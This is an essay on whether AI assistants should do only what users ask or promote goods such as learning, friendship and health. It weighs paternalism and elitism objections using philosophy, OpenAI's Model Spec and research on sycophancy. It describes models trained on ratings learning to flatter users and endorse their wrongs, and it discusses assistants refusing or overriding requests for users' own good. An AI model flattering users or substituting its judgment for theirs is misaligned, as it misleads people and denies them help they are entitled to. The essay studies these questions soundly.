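# Elitism and paternalism objections to AI that promotes goods users do not seek

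## What it means for an AI to promote a good its user did not ask for

Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude have to decide whether an assistant should do only what its user asks or also steer the user toward things that are good for people in general, such as learning, friendship and health. Critics call this steering paternalistic because it puts someone else's view of the user's good ahead of the user's own choice. They also call it elitist because the goods may reflect only the tastes of whoever chose them. Both objections also appear in older philosophical debates, mostly about governments, doctors and parents.

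Companies give different answers. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, describes the assistant as "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers". OpenAI places as many of its instructions as it can at a level that users can override, in order to "avoid being paternalistic". *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training its model Claude, goes further by asking Claude to weigh the user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, "without being paternalistic or dishonest". Both companies reject paternalism but ask for different behavior, so the word needs a definition before anyone can tell whether either company avoids it.

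In the first of three invented cases, a university student has an essay due in the morning and asks an AI assistant to write it. The course permits AI help, so only her learning is at stake. The assistant could write the essay, or it could ask her to propose a thesis first.

In the second case, a man lives alone, sees few people, and talks every night to a companion chatbot, a program that talks like a friend or partner. He enjoys the conversations and has not asked for help meeting people. The chatbot could carry on as before, or it could bring up the choir he once mentioned.

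In the third case, a user tells an assistant to order a double cheeseburger, large fries and a cola. The assistant could place the order as given, or it could try to replace the fries with something healthier.

### Theories of welfare

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a person's life goes for that person. It differs from moral value. A gift to charity may be morally good, but that leaves open whether it is good for the giver (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Well-Being*). Heathwood's *Welfare* (2010) also distinguishes what is good for a person in itself from what is good only for its effects. Regular exercise may make a life go better, but a philosopher of welfare wants to know which of its effects makes the life better, and why.

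Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, sorted the answers into three kinds, and most writers still use his scheme. Hedonists hold that only pleasure is good in itself for a person and only pain is bad. A hedonist would ask whether the man's nightly talks with his companion chatbot improve the balance of pleasure over pain across his life. Friends would be good for him to the extent that he enjoyed them or they spared him pain.

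Desire theorists hold that your life goes well to the extent that you get what you want, but they disagree about which wants count. Parfit imagines that someone injects you with an addictive drug and then supplies it free for life. The drug brings no pleasure, but you wake each morning with a very strong desire for another dose, which you then satisfy. If welfare were simply the sum of satisfied desires, the injection would have made your life better. Parfit finds this implausible and prefers a version that counts only "global" preferences, those about one's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. The two versions can differ about the chatbot. The man satisfies a desire every night, which counts as a benefit on the first version, but on the second, it matters whether he prefers a life with this habit in it. Other desire theorists count what a person would want if fully informed.

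Objective-list theorists hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's sample list includes knowledge, rational activity, moral goodness, developing one's abilities, raising children well, and appreciating true beauty. In *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, Fletcher (2013) instead lists achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect, and virtue.

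These lists fit the three cases unevenly. Two entries on Parfit's list support promoting the student's learning, but none covers friendship. Fletcher's list includes friendship but not knowledge, which he suggests one could treat as a kind of achievement or virtue. Health is on neither list, so anyone who wanted to use either list to justify trimming the burger order would have to argue that health is a means to the listed goods, or add it.

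Parfit also gives examples of things that are bad for people, including being deceived, manipulated and deprived of liberty. Rice (2013), in *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being*, counts autonomy among the goods. On either view, an assistant that promotes one good by heavy-handed means can leave its user worse off by the list's own standard.

Perfectionism is easy to confuse with the objective-list theory, but it explains why things are good for people, which a bare list does not. Perfectionists say that these things develop or perfect human nature. On one reading of Aristotle, contemplation belongs to the best life because the capacity for it is central to what human beings are. Fletcher compares the difference to that between the Ten Commandments, which list wrong actions, and the theory that actions are wrong because God forbids them. A list theorist may accept the perfectionist's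 explanation, look for another, or hold that there are several basic goods and nothing further explains them. If someone asks why learning is on the list and karaoke is not, a perfectionist has an answer to defend, while the others may have only their considered judgment. Fletcher replies that hedonists and desire theorists face the same difficulty, because they too have to stop explaining somewhere.

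### What counts as paternalism

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, proposes that one party acts paternalistically toward another by doing something, or by omitting to do it, when three conditions hold:

1. The act or omission interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy.
2. The other person has not consented to it.
3. The first party does it only because of a belief that it will improve the other person's welfare, or otherwise promote that person's interests, values or good.

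The definition covers individuals and institutions as well as states, so it can apply to a company and its chatbot. Dworkin finds the first condition, interference, the trickiest. He counts threatening force, lying, withholding information a person has a right to, and imposing requirements as clear interference. Other cases are doubtful, such as a father who does not trust one child with money and leaves that child's share to a sibling, with instructions to use it in the first child's interests. The child had no legal claim to the money, and Dworkin doubts that the father has interfered with anything.

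The second condition is met whenever the person has not consented, even if they don't object or don't know what is happening. But consent given in advance removes the paternalism. If the burger customer told the assistant in January to refuse all his weekday fast-food orders, the assistant is following his instruction when it refuses one in March.

The third condition excludes many actions that users might call paternalistic. For example, one aim of the *Model Spec* is to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. A refusal that served only that aim might annoy the user as much as a lecture about health, but it would not be paternalism in Dworkin's sense. Refusals with mixed motives are harder to classify, and Dworkin leaves open whether the "only" in his condition is too strong.

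Philosophers further divide paternalism into soft and hard forms. Soft paternalists would interfere only to establish whether a person is acting voluntarily and with knowledge of the facts. In the standard example, from John Stuart Mill, a man is about to walk onto a damaged bridge, and a bystander cannot warn him because they share no language. A soft paternalist would hold him back by force, but would let him go on if he knew about the damage and wanted to cross anyway. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even then.

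The distinction between weak and strong paternalism concerns means and ends. A weak paternalist would make drivers wear seat belts if they really prefer safety to convenience, because driving without one defeats their own purpose. A strong paternalist would also make a motorcyclist wear a helmet even if he prefers the wind in his hair to safety, because the paternalist thinks that preference is mistaken. Usage varies, and *Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws*, an article on the definition of hard paternalism, treats "hard" and "strong" as synonyms.

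The student's case shows why it helps to keep the two distinctions separate. If she has said that she wants to become a better writer, an assistant that withholds the essay for her benefit serves a goal she already has, and the paternalism is weak. If she wants only the credit, the assistant is assuming that she ought to want something else, and the paternalism is strong. Strong paternalism therefore requires a view about which goals are worth having, which a list of objective goods could supply, while weak paternalism doesn't require such a list.

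### A ladder of means

An assistant can promote a good gently or forcefully. Public-health ethics already ranks interventions this way, using what the Nuffield Council on Bioethics calls an "intervention ladder". The council's *Response to the Department of Health and Social Care’s consultation* on calorie labelling applies the ladder to restaurant food. It runs from doing nothing and providing information, through changing defaults, such as serving a healthier side dish as standard with chips as an option, to taxes, restrictions and the removal of choice. Higher rungs intrude more and so need a stronger justification. An assistant has fewer rungs available because it cannot impose taxes.

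| Means | What happens to the burger order | Interference? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | The assistant places the order. | No |
| Offer | It mentions once that the chain sells a smaller meal, then places whichever order the user confirms. | Usually not |
| Encourage | It argues for the smaller meal before placing the order the user wants. | Usually not, but open to dispute |
| Nudge | It puts the smaller meal in the basket, and the user can switch back with one tap. | Disputed |
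| Withhold or add friction | It leaves the large fries off the menu it displays, or demands three confirmations. | Usually |
| Refuse | It does not place the order. | Depends on what the user is entitled to |

If the user has agreed to none of this in advance and the designers care only about his health, Dworkin's second and third conditions are met on every rung above the first. Whether the AI's action on one of those rungs is paternalistic then depends on whether it interferes with the user.

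An offer is usually not paternalistic, because the user keeps every option he had and learns of one more. Dworkin says much the same about the warning on a cigarette packet, which in his view interferes with no smoker's liberty or autonomy. But Tsai (2014) argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* that even giving someone good reasons can be paternalistic when it springs from distrust of the person's capacity to recognize or weigh them. The reasons can then convey an insult or intrude on the person's own affairs. Mentioning a smaller meal once hardly does that, but mentioning it with every order, to a user who has twice said that he knows what is in a cheeseburger, comes much closer. Encouragement is therefore riskier than an offer. It is not obvious how Tsai's test applies to software, which may have no attitude toward the user. In that case, any distrust would belong to the people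 who decided that the software should give advice with burger orders.

A nudge changes how options appear without removing any of them. Its advocates call this "libertarian paternalism", but Dworkin thinks they use "paternalism" so broadly that "benevolence" would serve as well. He has a narrower worry, that a nudge limits autonomy if the person, on becoming aware of it, would reject its influence and the nudge would stop working. A user who notices the changed basket and doesn't mind has lost nothing, but has grounds for complaint if they never notice and would have switched back.

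Withholding the fries clearly meets the first condition when the assistant lies to the user by saying they have sold out. Leaving them off the menu is interference if the user has a right to the full menu, which is a moral question that the definition cannot settle. The three confirmations impose a requirement on him, which is another of Dworkin's clear cases.

Refusal may not be the most paternalistic rung on the ladder. The burger customer can still call the restaurant himself, and if he had no claim on the assistant's help, his position is roughly that of the child in the inheritance case. Refusal is more clearly paternalistic if he pays for a service that promises to place any order, or if he is housebound and has no other way to get a meal. The ladder ranks means by how far the assistant departs from the request, so an open refusal can rank above a lie about the fries and still be a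 less clear case of paternalism.

*A balanced intervention ladder* (2015) criticizes the Nuffield model for assuming that people are most autonomous when left alone, and proposes a two-sided ladder on which some interventions increase autonomy. The student's case lends this some support. If the assistant offers to work through her thesis with her and she accepts, she may end up better able to write what she wants than if it had produced the text for her.

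### Two separate objections

The paternalism objection concerns what an assistant may do to promote a good, while the elitism objection concerns what is on the list of goods and how it got there. Philosophers sometimes use "elitist" more loosely, for any theory on which things can be good for people who neither enjoy nor want them. Heathwood describes a man who finds the highest forms of intellectual activity hollow and is much happier with carpentry and softball. Heathwood finds it hard to believe that studying organic chemistry for its own sake would improve this man's life. This argument concerns whether the study benefits him. The elitism objection in the strict sense adds the suspicion that intellectual activity is on the list because the people who write such lists enjoy it.

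Either objection can succeed where the other fails. Suppose friendship really is good for everyone, including the man with the companion chatbot. He has paid for unlimited use, but the company cuts him off after twenty minutes a night, without his agreement, solely so that he will go out and meet people. This meets all three of Dworkin's conditions for paternalism. The company is right that friendship is good for him, but it still needs to justify cutting him off because, as Fletcher notes, the fact that something is good for you does not give others permission to foist it on you.

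Suppose the list is biased. The people who wrote it included chamber music and left out karaoke because they go to chamber concerts. The chatbot mentions a string quartet's open rehearsal, the man says it is not for him, and the subject does not come up again. The paternalism objection does not apply, because nobody has interfered with his liberty or autonomy, but the elitism objection applies in full. The people who wrote the list could answer it only by defending or changing what they included.

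Paternalism does not require a list of goods. Suppose the man has said that he wants friends, and the company locks the app on Friday evenings to help him make some. The company is acting on his own desires, not on anyone's idea of the good life, but it is still interfering without his consent.

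## The case for an AI that does what its user asks

An assistant that defers to its user places the burger order as given, writes the student's essay and talks to the lonely man for as long as he likes. People who defend this kind of assistant can agree that junk food is harmful and that friends matter, but they think the decision belongs to the user. They accept that the assistant may mention what it knows and may refuse to help someone hurt other people. They object when it acts on its makers' view of what would be good for an adult who has asked for something else. Their arguments rest on different grounds, so evidence that refutes one may not affect another.

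### Who knows best

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society should not compel adults to do something merely because it would be good for them. One reason he gave was that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances best, having "means of knowledge immeasurably surpassing those that can be possessed by any one else". Outsiders, he argued, have to rely on general presumptions that may be false or that they may misapply. Mill also thought that people care more about their own well-being than almost anyone else does.

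The burger order illustrates this argument well. The assistant may draw on everything published about saturated fat, but the user knows whether he skipped lunch, whether the burger is a treat or a nightly habit, and how much he cares about living to ninety.

This is only a presumption about who is more likely to be right, and it weakens when the other party knows more. People usually know their aims better than how to achieve them, and an assistant may know far more than its user about drug interactions or mortgage terms. Mill himself made an exception for goods whose value people cannot see until they have them. In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), he defended public support for education and wrote that "the uncultivated cannot be competent judges of cultivation". The student may likewise not see the value of writing well until they can do it.

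An assistant can also learn a good deal about a particular person. Mill's outsider had only presumptions about people in general, whereas a chatbot may have a year of someone's conversations to draw on, though it still has only what the user chose to type.

Some users even ask the AI to make judgments for them. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied people who treat chatbots as authorities on subjective personal questions, such as whether a relationship is right for them. Across 68,000 prompts from public datasets, this use grew between 2023 and 2026 and was more common among younger users. The researchers then analyzed 140,000 prompts that 52 participants donated from their own histories. Participants were often unaware that they used chatbots this way, and they expressed dissatisfaction once they saw the analysis. The sample is small, and the dissatisfaction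 may not last. But Mill's argument depends on a request expressing the user's own judgment, and a woman who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband is asking for someone else's. If the assistant answers, it does what she asked but also takes over the decision. A defender of deference might prefer that it help her think the matter through, but that would depart from what she asked.

### The right to decide badly

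If the assistant is right about the fries, the argument from knowledge fails, but the user can still answer that it is his lunch. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg built a theory on that kind of answer in *Harm to Self* (1986), which compares a person to a sovereign state. A country may run its railways worse than its neighbor would, but the neighbor has no right to take them over. On Feinberg's view, adults have similar authority over the part of their lives that mainly concerns themselves, and they keep it even when they use it foolishly.

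Feinberg is a soft paternalist, so the authority covers only voluntary choices. In his earlier *Legal Paternalism* (1971), he imagines a patient who asks for a drug that the doctor says will harm him. If the patient wrongly believes the drug is safe, he is like the man at Mill's damaged bridge, and Feinberg sides with the doctor. If the patient says he wants to be harmed, Feinberg presumes that something is wrong until there is evidence otherwise. The hard case is a patient who accepts the facts and says the pleasure is worth the harm. Feinberg's principle favors this patient, provided his choice is voluntary. Feinberg also asks for stronger evidence that a choice is voluntary as the harm becomes graver and harder to undo. An assistant built on his principles would order the burger at once but might ask for confirmation before cashing in a pension.

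A right against interference does not establish a right to help, though. A friend who declines to fetch someone a sixth drink has not interfered with him. Feinberg's argument supports an assistant that does what its user asks only if we add a claim about what assistants are for. OpenAI offers one: it expects AI to become a foundational technology comparable to basic internet infrastructure, and gives this as its reason for imposing few rules that nobody can override. A broadband provider that blocked gambling sites for its customers' own good would be exercising power over their lives, even though it was only withholding a service. The strength of the comparison depends on how much people rely on one assistant, so it is weak for someone with five free alternatives.

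### The insult in being overruled

A man might resent an assistant that swapped his fries even if the swap did him good and he could reverse it with one tap. Seana Shiffrin and Jonathan Quong both explain this resentment by the judgment behind the swap. In *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000), Shiffrin describes paternalism as substituting your own judgment or agency for another person's, on a matter within that person's control, because you think yours is superior. It can consist in doing nothing, and it need not restrict anyone's liberty. Shiffrin therefore doesn't need to settle whether refusing to write the student's essay interferes with her, which Dworkin's definition left in doubt. If the assistant refuses because its designers think they know better than the student how she should spend her evening, they have treated her paternalistically.

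The same refusal can be innocent if the motive is different. Shiffrin's example is the doctrine under which courts decline to enforce grossly unfair contracts. Critics call this paternalism toward the weaker party, but she replies that a court may not want to use its power to support exploitation. Likewise, a company could decline to write essays because it does not want to be a ghostwriter, and this would not insult the student.

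Quong, in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), connects the insult to a person's standing as a free and equal citizen. He argues that adults owe one another recognition as people who can form and pursue their own idea of a good life, and that acting on a low estimate of another adult's ability to do so denies that recognition. He applies this even to gentle policies. If a government subsidizes opera tickets when it could have given people the cash, Quong suspects that it does not trust them to spend the money well. The lonely man could have a similar suspicion about a chatbot that brings up the choir.

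This account explains why people can resent even trivial interventions, but it has trouble with judgments that are true. Nearly everyone decides badly when tired, including people who design assistants. A designer who adds a confirmation step at two in the morning because she would want one herself is not looking down on anybody. Quong can reply that adults owe each other equal standing however well they choose on a given night, but then it is less clear what the insult is. He also accepts that weightier reasons can override the wrong, so an insult over fries would matter little if the intervention prevented a serious injury.

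### Opportunity in place of true preferences

Behavioral economists have found that choices shift with details that seem irrelevant, such as which dish comes first on a cafeteria counter. Many conclude that people have true preferences, which errors distort, and that good policy would satisfy those preferences. An AI company could reason the same way and train a model to predict what each user would want with full information and perfect self-control.

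The economist Robert Sugden doubts that people have hidden, error-free preferences to predict. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), which he wrote with Infante and Lecouteux, discusses a man in a cafeteria who picks whichever of cake and fruit is more prominent. Someone with the same tastes and flawless reasoning might also feel more like cake when it is in front of him. This would not be a mistake in logic, so removing errors would not uncover a hidden preference for fruit.

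In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden proposes judging economic arrangements by opportunity, meaning whether people can get whatever they might want and are willing to pay for, as long as someone is willing to supply it. Their wants may be inconsistent or change from day to day, and no expert has to work out what they really prefer. By this standard, an assistant does well if it keeps the large fries on the menu, adds the smaller meal, and lets the man choose differently on Tuesday than he did on Monday.

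Sugden's criterion is less useful where the assistant cannot help influencing the choice, since it has to mention one of the meals first. Choices made now can also limit later opportunities. A student who never learns to write may have fewer options at thirty. Sugden would leave that choice to her, because he thinks a responsible person treats her past and future choices as her own. Some people do take that attitude toward their younger selves, but many who regret how they spent their twenties do not.

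### When a company does the steering

Mill worried about law and public opinion, and Feinberg about criminal law. A company cannot fine or imprison anyone, but it may still need as much justification as a state because people have less say over its rules. A government that taxes sugar has usually won an election, and people can challenge the tax in court. Nobody voted for the staff who write an assistant's rules. OpenAI collects public comments, and *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it has asked people where they disagree with the balance it strikes, but its own staff still approve the final text. A user who thinks the assistant has misjudged him can complain or rephrase his request, but he cannot appeal to an independent tribunal.

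A mistake about what is good for people is worse when an AI makes it, because it reaches every user at once. A pushy friend bothers one person, whose other friends make different mistakes. A company writes one default for hundreds of millions of people, so if it overvalues going to bed early, its assistant will nag all of them, including nurses who work nights.

The company also makes money from the people it is steering. If it claims to know what is good for them, it can present what raises revenue as good for them too, and users may struggle to tell the difference. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits the company to optimizing responses for user benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", but OpenAI still has to decide which time is beneficial.

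Users can at least leave an AI product more easily than citizens can leave a state. OpenAI relies on a similar check when it gives broad latitude to developers, the businesses that build products on its models, because it trusts that those with overly restrictive rules will be less competitive. Competition can also discourage lecturing, and in March 2026 OpenAI adjusted GPT-5.3 Instant to give fewer unnecessary caveats. But competition rewards whatever pleases users in the moment, including sycophancy, which is unwarranted agreement or praise. A company that sells companionship profits when the lonely man keeps talking. Its commercial interests are a reason to distrust it both when it steers him elsewhere and when it gives him what he asks for.

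### OpenAI's rules

The latest version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. The revised rules rest on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This is a little different from obeying them and, read literally, could favor asking the student for a thesis before writing anything.

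OpenAI is more direct about paternalism. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's warning that a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants undermines human agency "by substituting its own judgment". This is close to Shiffrin's definition of paternalism. As Mowshowitz reads the policy, the model should warn people who are about to do something foolish and then let them do it. He finds the new Model Spec similar in philosophy and practice to the old one.

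Most of the rules are defaults, which apply when nobody has stated a preference. OpenAI sorts them into levels. Hints can override guideline-level defaults, such as tone, so asking for a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. Only an explicit instruction can override user-level defaults, such as truthfulness and objectivity. OpenAI wants any shift in factual stance to be visible to the user, and the model should not infer from a user's apparent mood that they want to hear only one side of a question.

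OpenAI's reason for leaving so much to users resembles the worry about mandates. If it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". So although OpenAI aims to benefit humanity, it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own. In its example, a model asked for a tobacco company's business plan should write it without first asking the user to justify the business ethically.

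OpenAI makes an exception for teenagers. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17 because, it said, their developmental needs differ from those of adults. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the model should refuse to take part in dangerous activities or to help a teenager conceal harm. If there is a credible risk, it should offer safer alternatives and encourage the teenager to involve parents or other trusted adults. OpenAI clarified the rules on relational interactions with teenagers in August 2026. Mill also excluded children from his principle, and Feinberg attributed sovereignty to competent adults. Still, age is a crude test of judgment, and a company that uses it is relying on the kind of general presumption that Mill distrusted.

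Another exception applies to adults. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language or behavior that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. OpenAI placed it at root level, so neither users nor developers can override it. If the lonely man asked ChatGPT to tell him every night that he needed nobody else, his request would conflict with this rule. OpenAI could answer that it is limiting only its own product, and that he remains free to avoid everyone he knows. But if the rule is meant for his own good and rests on a belief that he cannot judge that good well enough himself, Shiffrin and Quong would call it paternalistic.

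### What a request leaves out

People usually want more than they put into a request. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. Nobody in this debate thinks the assistant has served him. Critics of deference ask why, if an assistant should look past a user's words to his aim, it should stop at his most immediate aim. For example, a student wants an essay because she wants to pass a course, and she may want to pass because she hopes for a career that requires writing.

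Defenders reply that interpreting a request is different from overriding it, because an assistant that is only interpreting gives way when the user corrects it. OpenAI applies this to a user about to send an angry email. The model may point out that he might regret it and help him reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what he will eventually decide as a decision he has already made. If he still wants to send the email, the model should let him.

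This works as long as someone is there to correct the assistant. An assistant that runs errands overnight has to act on its best guess, and the user may not learn of a mistake until morning. Checking every guess has drawbacks too. If the student said in September that she did not want writing lessons, an assistant that offers one with every essay is no longer trying to find out what she means. An assistant also cannot find a wish that someone has stopped having because it seemed out of reach, which philosophers call adaptive preference.

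Some people also want incompatible things. Suppose the lonely man asked the chatbot last month to help him stick to his goal of making friends. Tonight he has choir practice at seven, and at half past six he asks it to stay and talk. The chatbot can follow his earlier request by reminding him of choir, or his later one by continuing to talk. OpenAI's chain of command generally gives priority to the later instruction when two from the same person conflict. That makes the chatbot's behavior predictable, but it does not show that what he asks for tonight should have more authority over his life than what he asked for last month.

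## The case for an AI that looks after its user's long-term good

A chatbot that always follows the latest instruction will keep chatting with a lonely man whenever he asks, even if he misses choir practice. People who want AI to look after its users' long-term good think today's assistants tend to behave in a similar way because companies have trained them to give answers that people like when they read them. Such an answer can please someone at first but leave them worse off months later.

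On this view, deference already fails by its own standard, which is to do what users ask. Suppose a woman asks whether she was wrong to miss her sister's wedding. If the assistant tells her what she hopes to hear, it has neither done what she asked nor done her any good.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare assistants with the people we trust for advice. A good therapist does not accept every story a client brings, and a good mentor does not praise every idea. We trust them because they are willing to say unwelcome things. Anderson and colleagues also mention a parent who refuses a child candy. A critic would focus on that comparison, since the users are adults. The therapist is a better model because adults choose their therapists and can leave them.

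### How training rewards the pleasing answer

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually adjust it using people's judgments, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Suppose a user asks why someone they are dating has not replied for three days. Raters see two possible answers and pick the better one. The first says the person is probably just busy, and the second asks whether this has happened before and what the user would think if it kept happening.

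If raters tend to pick the reassuring answer, a scoring model trained on their choices learns to give similar answers high scores. Developers then adjust the assistant to earn high scores, and it becomes more reassuring with everyone, including people whose problems no rater saw.

A model can learn to flatter users even if nobody wants it to. Raters may only be rewarding kindness, but kind answers often agree with the user too, and a single rating does not separate the two. For example, "I can see why that hurt" offers support, while "you were right to walk out" endorses a decision. Anderson and colleagues argue that models trained on such ratings learn to confuse support with endorsement, which produces sycophancy.

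The comforting answer may be correct, since people are often busy. But if the user asks again every few days for six weeks and gets the same comfort each time, the answers together may lead the user to put off an honest look at the relationship. Raters would prefer each answer in its own comparison, and no rater judges the six weeks as a whole.

Developers could train an assistant on how things turned out, for example by asking users months later whether they regret what they did, but this information is scarce. Someone who exchanges two hundred messages with an assistant could rate every reply but can give only one later answer about regret, and most people will never be asked. That answer also doesn't show which reply mattered. A friend may have stepped in, or the outcome may have been the same without the assistant. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. Training tends to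 follow whatever signal is plentiful, which is usually approval or continued use.

Anderson and colleagues describe three ways to bring longer-term outcomes into training. The one that needs the fewest resources is to score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty or see the other person's side. Researchers would still have to check whether these features lead to better outcomes.

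Another method, which takes more resources, is to train a model to predict from an unfinished conversation how things will turn out. Suppose it estimates the chance that the user will later be glad of the conversation at 40% after the first reply, 30% after the second and 70% after the third. Developers can then subtract 10 points from the second reply's score and add 40 to the third's. The total of 30 points equals the rise from the first estimate to the last, so the assistant gains nothing by raising the estimate midway and letting it fall again. This turns rare feedback into a score for each reply without changing which behavior scores best overall. But someone still has to decide what counts as a good outcome.

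The most expensive method compares whole conversations and favors those that leave users with less regret or greater clarity. Researchers don't have to assign credit to each reply, but they do have to follow users over time to learn the outcomes.

### Evidence that pleasing people can harm them

The best evidence that people like answers that may be bad for them comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). The researchers first tested 11 leading models on requests for advice and descriptions of things people had done or planned to do, and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, on average. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. They chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be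 in the wrong, yet the models affirmed the writer's actions in 51% of cases.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with a model set up to be sycophantic or not. Afterward, participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows how the sycophantic groups' ratings differed from the other groups' ratings on seven-point scales.

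| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with warm or machine-like wording | 804 | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, where people presumably already held firmer views. Even there, willingness to repair fell by an estimated 0.22 to 0.75 points (95% confidence interval). Neither using a colder tone nor labeling the reply as AI-generated significantly weakened these effects.

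Participants nevertheless preferred the sycophantic replies, rating them 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were about 13% more likely to say they would return to it. This supports the account of training above, because ratings like these would teach a model to flatter people. The support is indirect, since Cheng and colleagues did not train a model on the ratings.

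The experiments also compared endorsement only with criticism, without a neutral group, partly because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more contrite. The experiments also measured what people intended just after reading or chatting, so they cannot show whether anyone lost a friend.

It is also uncertain how far the harm falls on the user. An apology helps the person who receives it. In the live chats, the model had only the participant's account, so some participants may have been in the right. An objective-list theorist who counts friendship as a good could say that the sycophantic model made participants' lives worse if it led them to lose a friend. A desire theorist would first ask whether they wanted to keep the friend. An assistant that urges an apology for the other person's sake is not acting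 paternalistically in Dworkin's sense.

Some users notice flattery and dislike it. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some people complained about gushing opening lines, and others exposed the chatbot's flattery by proposing business ideas they knew were bad. One user with health anxiety said that ChatGPT gave them illness statistics whenever they asked, which kept them in a cycle of worry. But Cheng and colleagues' participants often called sycophantic models "objective" or "fair". People may notice praise for a dull question more easily than agreement with their side of a family quarrel.

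Noshin and colleagues also found that people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirmation and found it helpful. They therefore argue against removing sycophancy entirely. Anderson and colleagues can accept part of this argument, because they want assistants to keep offering emotional support while withholding unearned endorsement. But that approach would not satisfy users who want to be told, after a bad day, that they were right.

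### Coaching that the user has agreed to

Anderson and colleagues, at the University of Toronto and Purdue University, ask companies to offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode trained and tested for long-term well-being. They say companies can keep preference training for coding, summarizing and most other work.

Users would choose among three roles for the AI. In the student's case, a concierge would write the essay, a collaborator would work out the thesis with her, and a coach might ask her to draft the first paragraph herself. The coach would have to give a brief reason based on evidence or on goals she had stated, such as becoming a better writer. She could overrule it, change the goal or switch back to the concierge.

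A coach would also watch for patterns that single messages do not reveal, such as repeated requests for reassurance, lost sleep or growing reliance on the assistant for ordinary decisions. Anderson and colleagues want it to respond in steps, perhaps by slowing the conversation, naming the pattern and asking whether the user wants a different mode before suggesting outside help. Users may resist heavy-handed guidance, and the coach cannot help them if they switch it off.

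Watching for such patterns and later asking users how things went would require a company to collect intimate information. Anderson and colleagues accept the risk to privacy and propose voluntary follow-ups that gather as little as possible. They reply that companies already train on engagement and retention, which can shape users' lives without anyone checking the results. This is a good argument for studying how current assistants affect people, but it does not show that a company should keep a record of what users regret.

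Their proposal also relies on two standards that can conflict. A coach should appeal to the user's own goals, but its training would aim at outcomes that researchers choose. The tools they suggest for studies include the PERMA Profiler, a questionnaire that measures positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. That is close to an objective list. They also suggest the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which asks people to judge their lives by their own standards. A novelist who has given up most of her social life to finish a book might score well on the satisfaction scale and poorly on the relationships part of the PERMA Profiler. If developers trained the coach to raise PERMA scores, it might start asking about her friends when she had asked for help with a chapter.

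*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) defends a broader program. Seven of its sixteen authors are affiliated with Google DeepMind, one with OpenAI and one with Anthropic, and the others include researchers at Oxford, Stanford and Tufts. The paper argues that most work on alignment, the effort to make AI act as people intend, concentrates on preventing harm. An assistant could pass every safety test and still do little for its users. The paper compares this work to twentieth-century psychology, which produced a great deal of knowledge about mental illness but less about living well.

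They suggest that training a model toward human flourishing might also make it less sycophantic, so developers would not have to correct each fault after it appeared. They support this hypothesis mainly by citing studies in which positive psychology reduced psychiatric symptoms in people.

Their answer to the charge of paternalism depends on who sets the goal. In "consented guidance", users authorize an AI to help them align their current behavior with their higher-level goals. In "technocratic imposition", someone else defines or enforces those goals. By this standard, a chatbot guides the man if it reminds him about choir at his request, but imposes on him if it decides by itself that he needs a choir. Users who want an assistant that simply follows instructions should be able to have one.

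The contrast is less clear when a group consents for its members. Laukkonen and colleagues want communities as well as individuals to choose what their AI pursues. If a religious college chose an assistant that encourages daily prayer, a student who wanted only help with statistics would have had her goals chosen for her. She may have consented by enrolling, but that is much weaker consent than asking for a coach.

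### Anthropic's constitution

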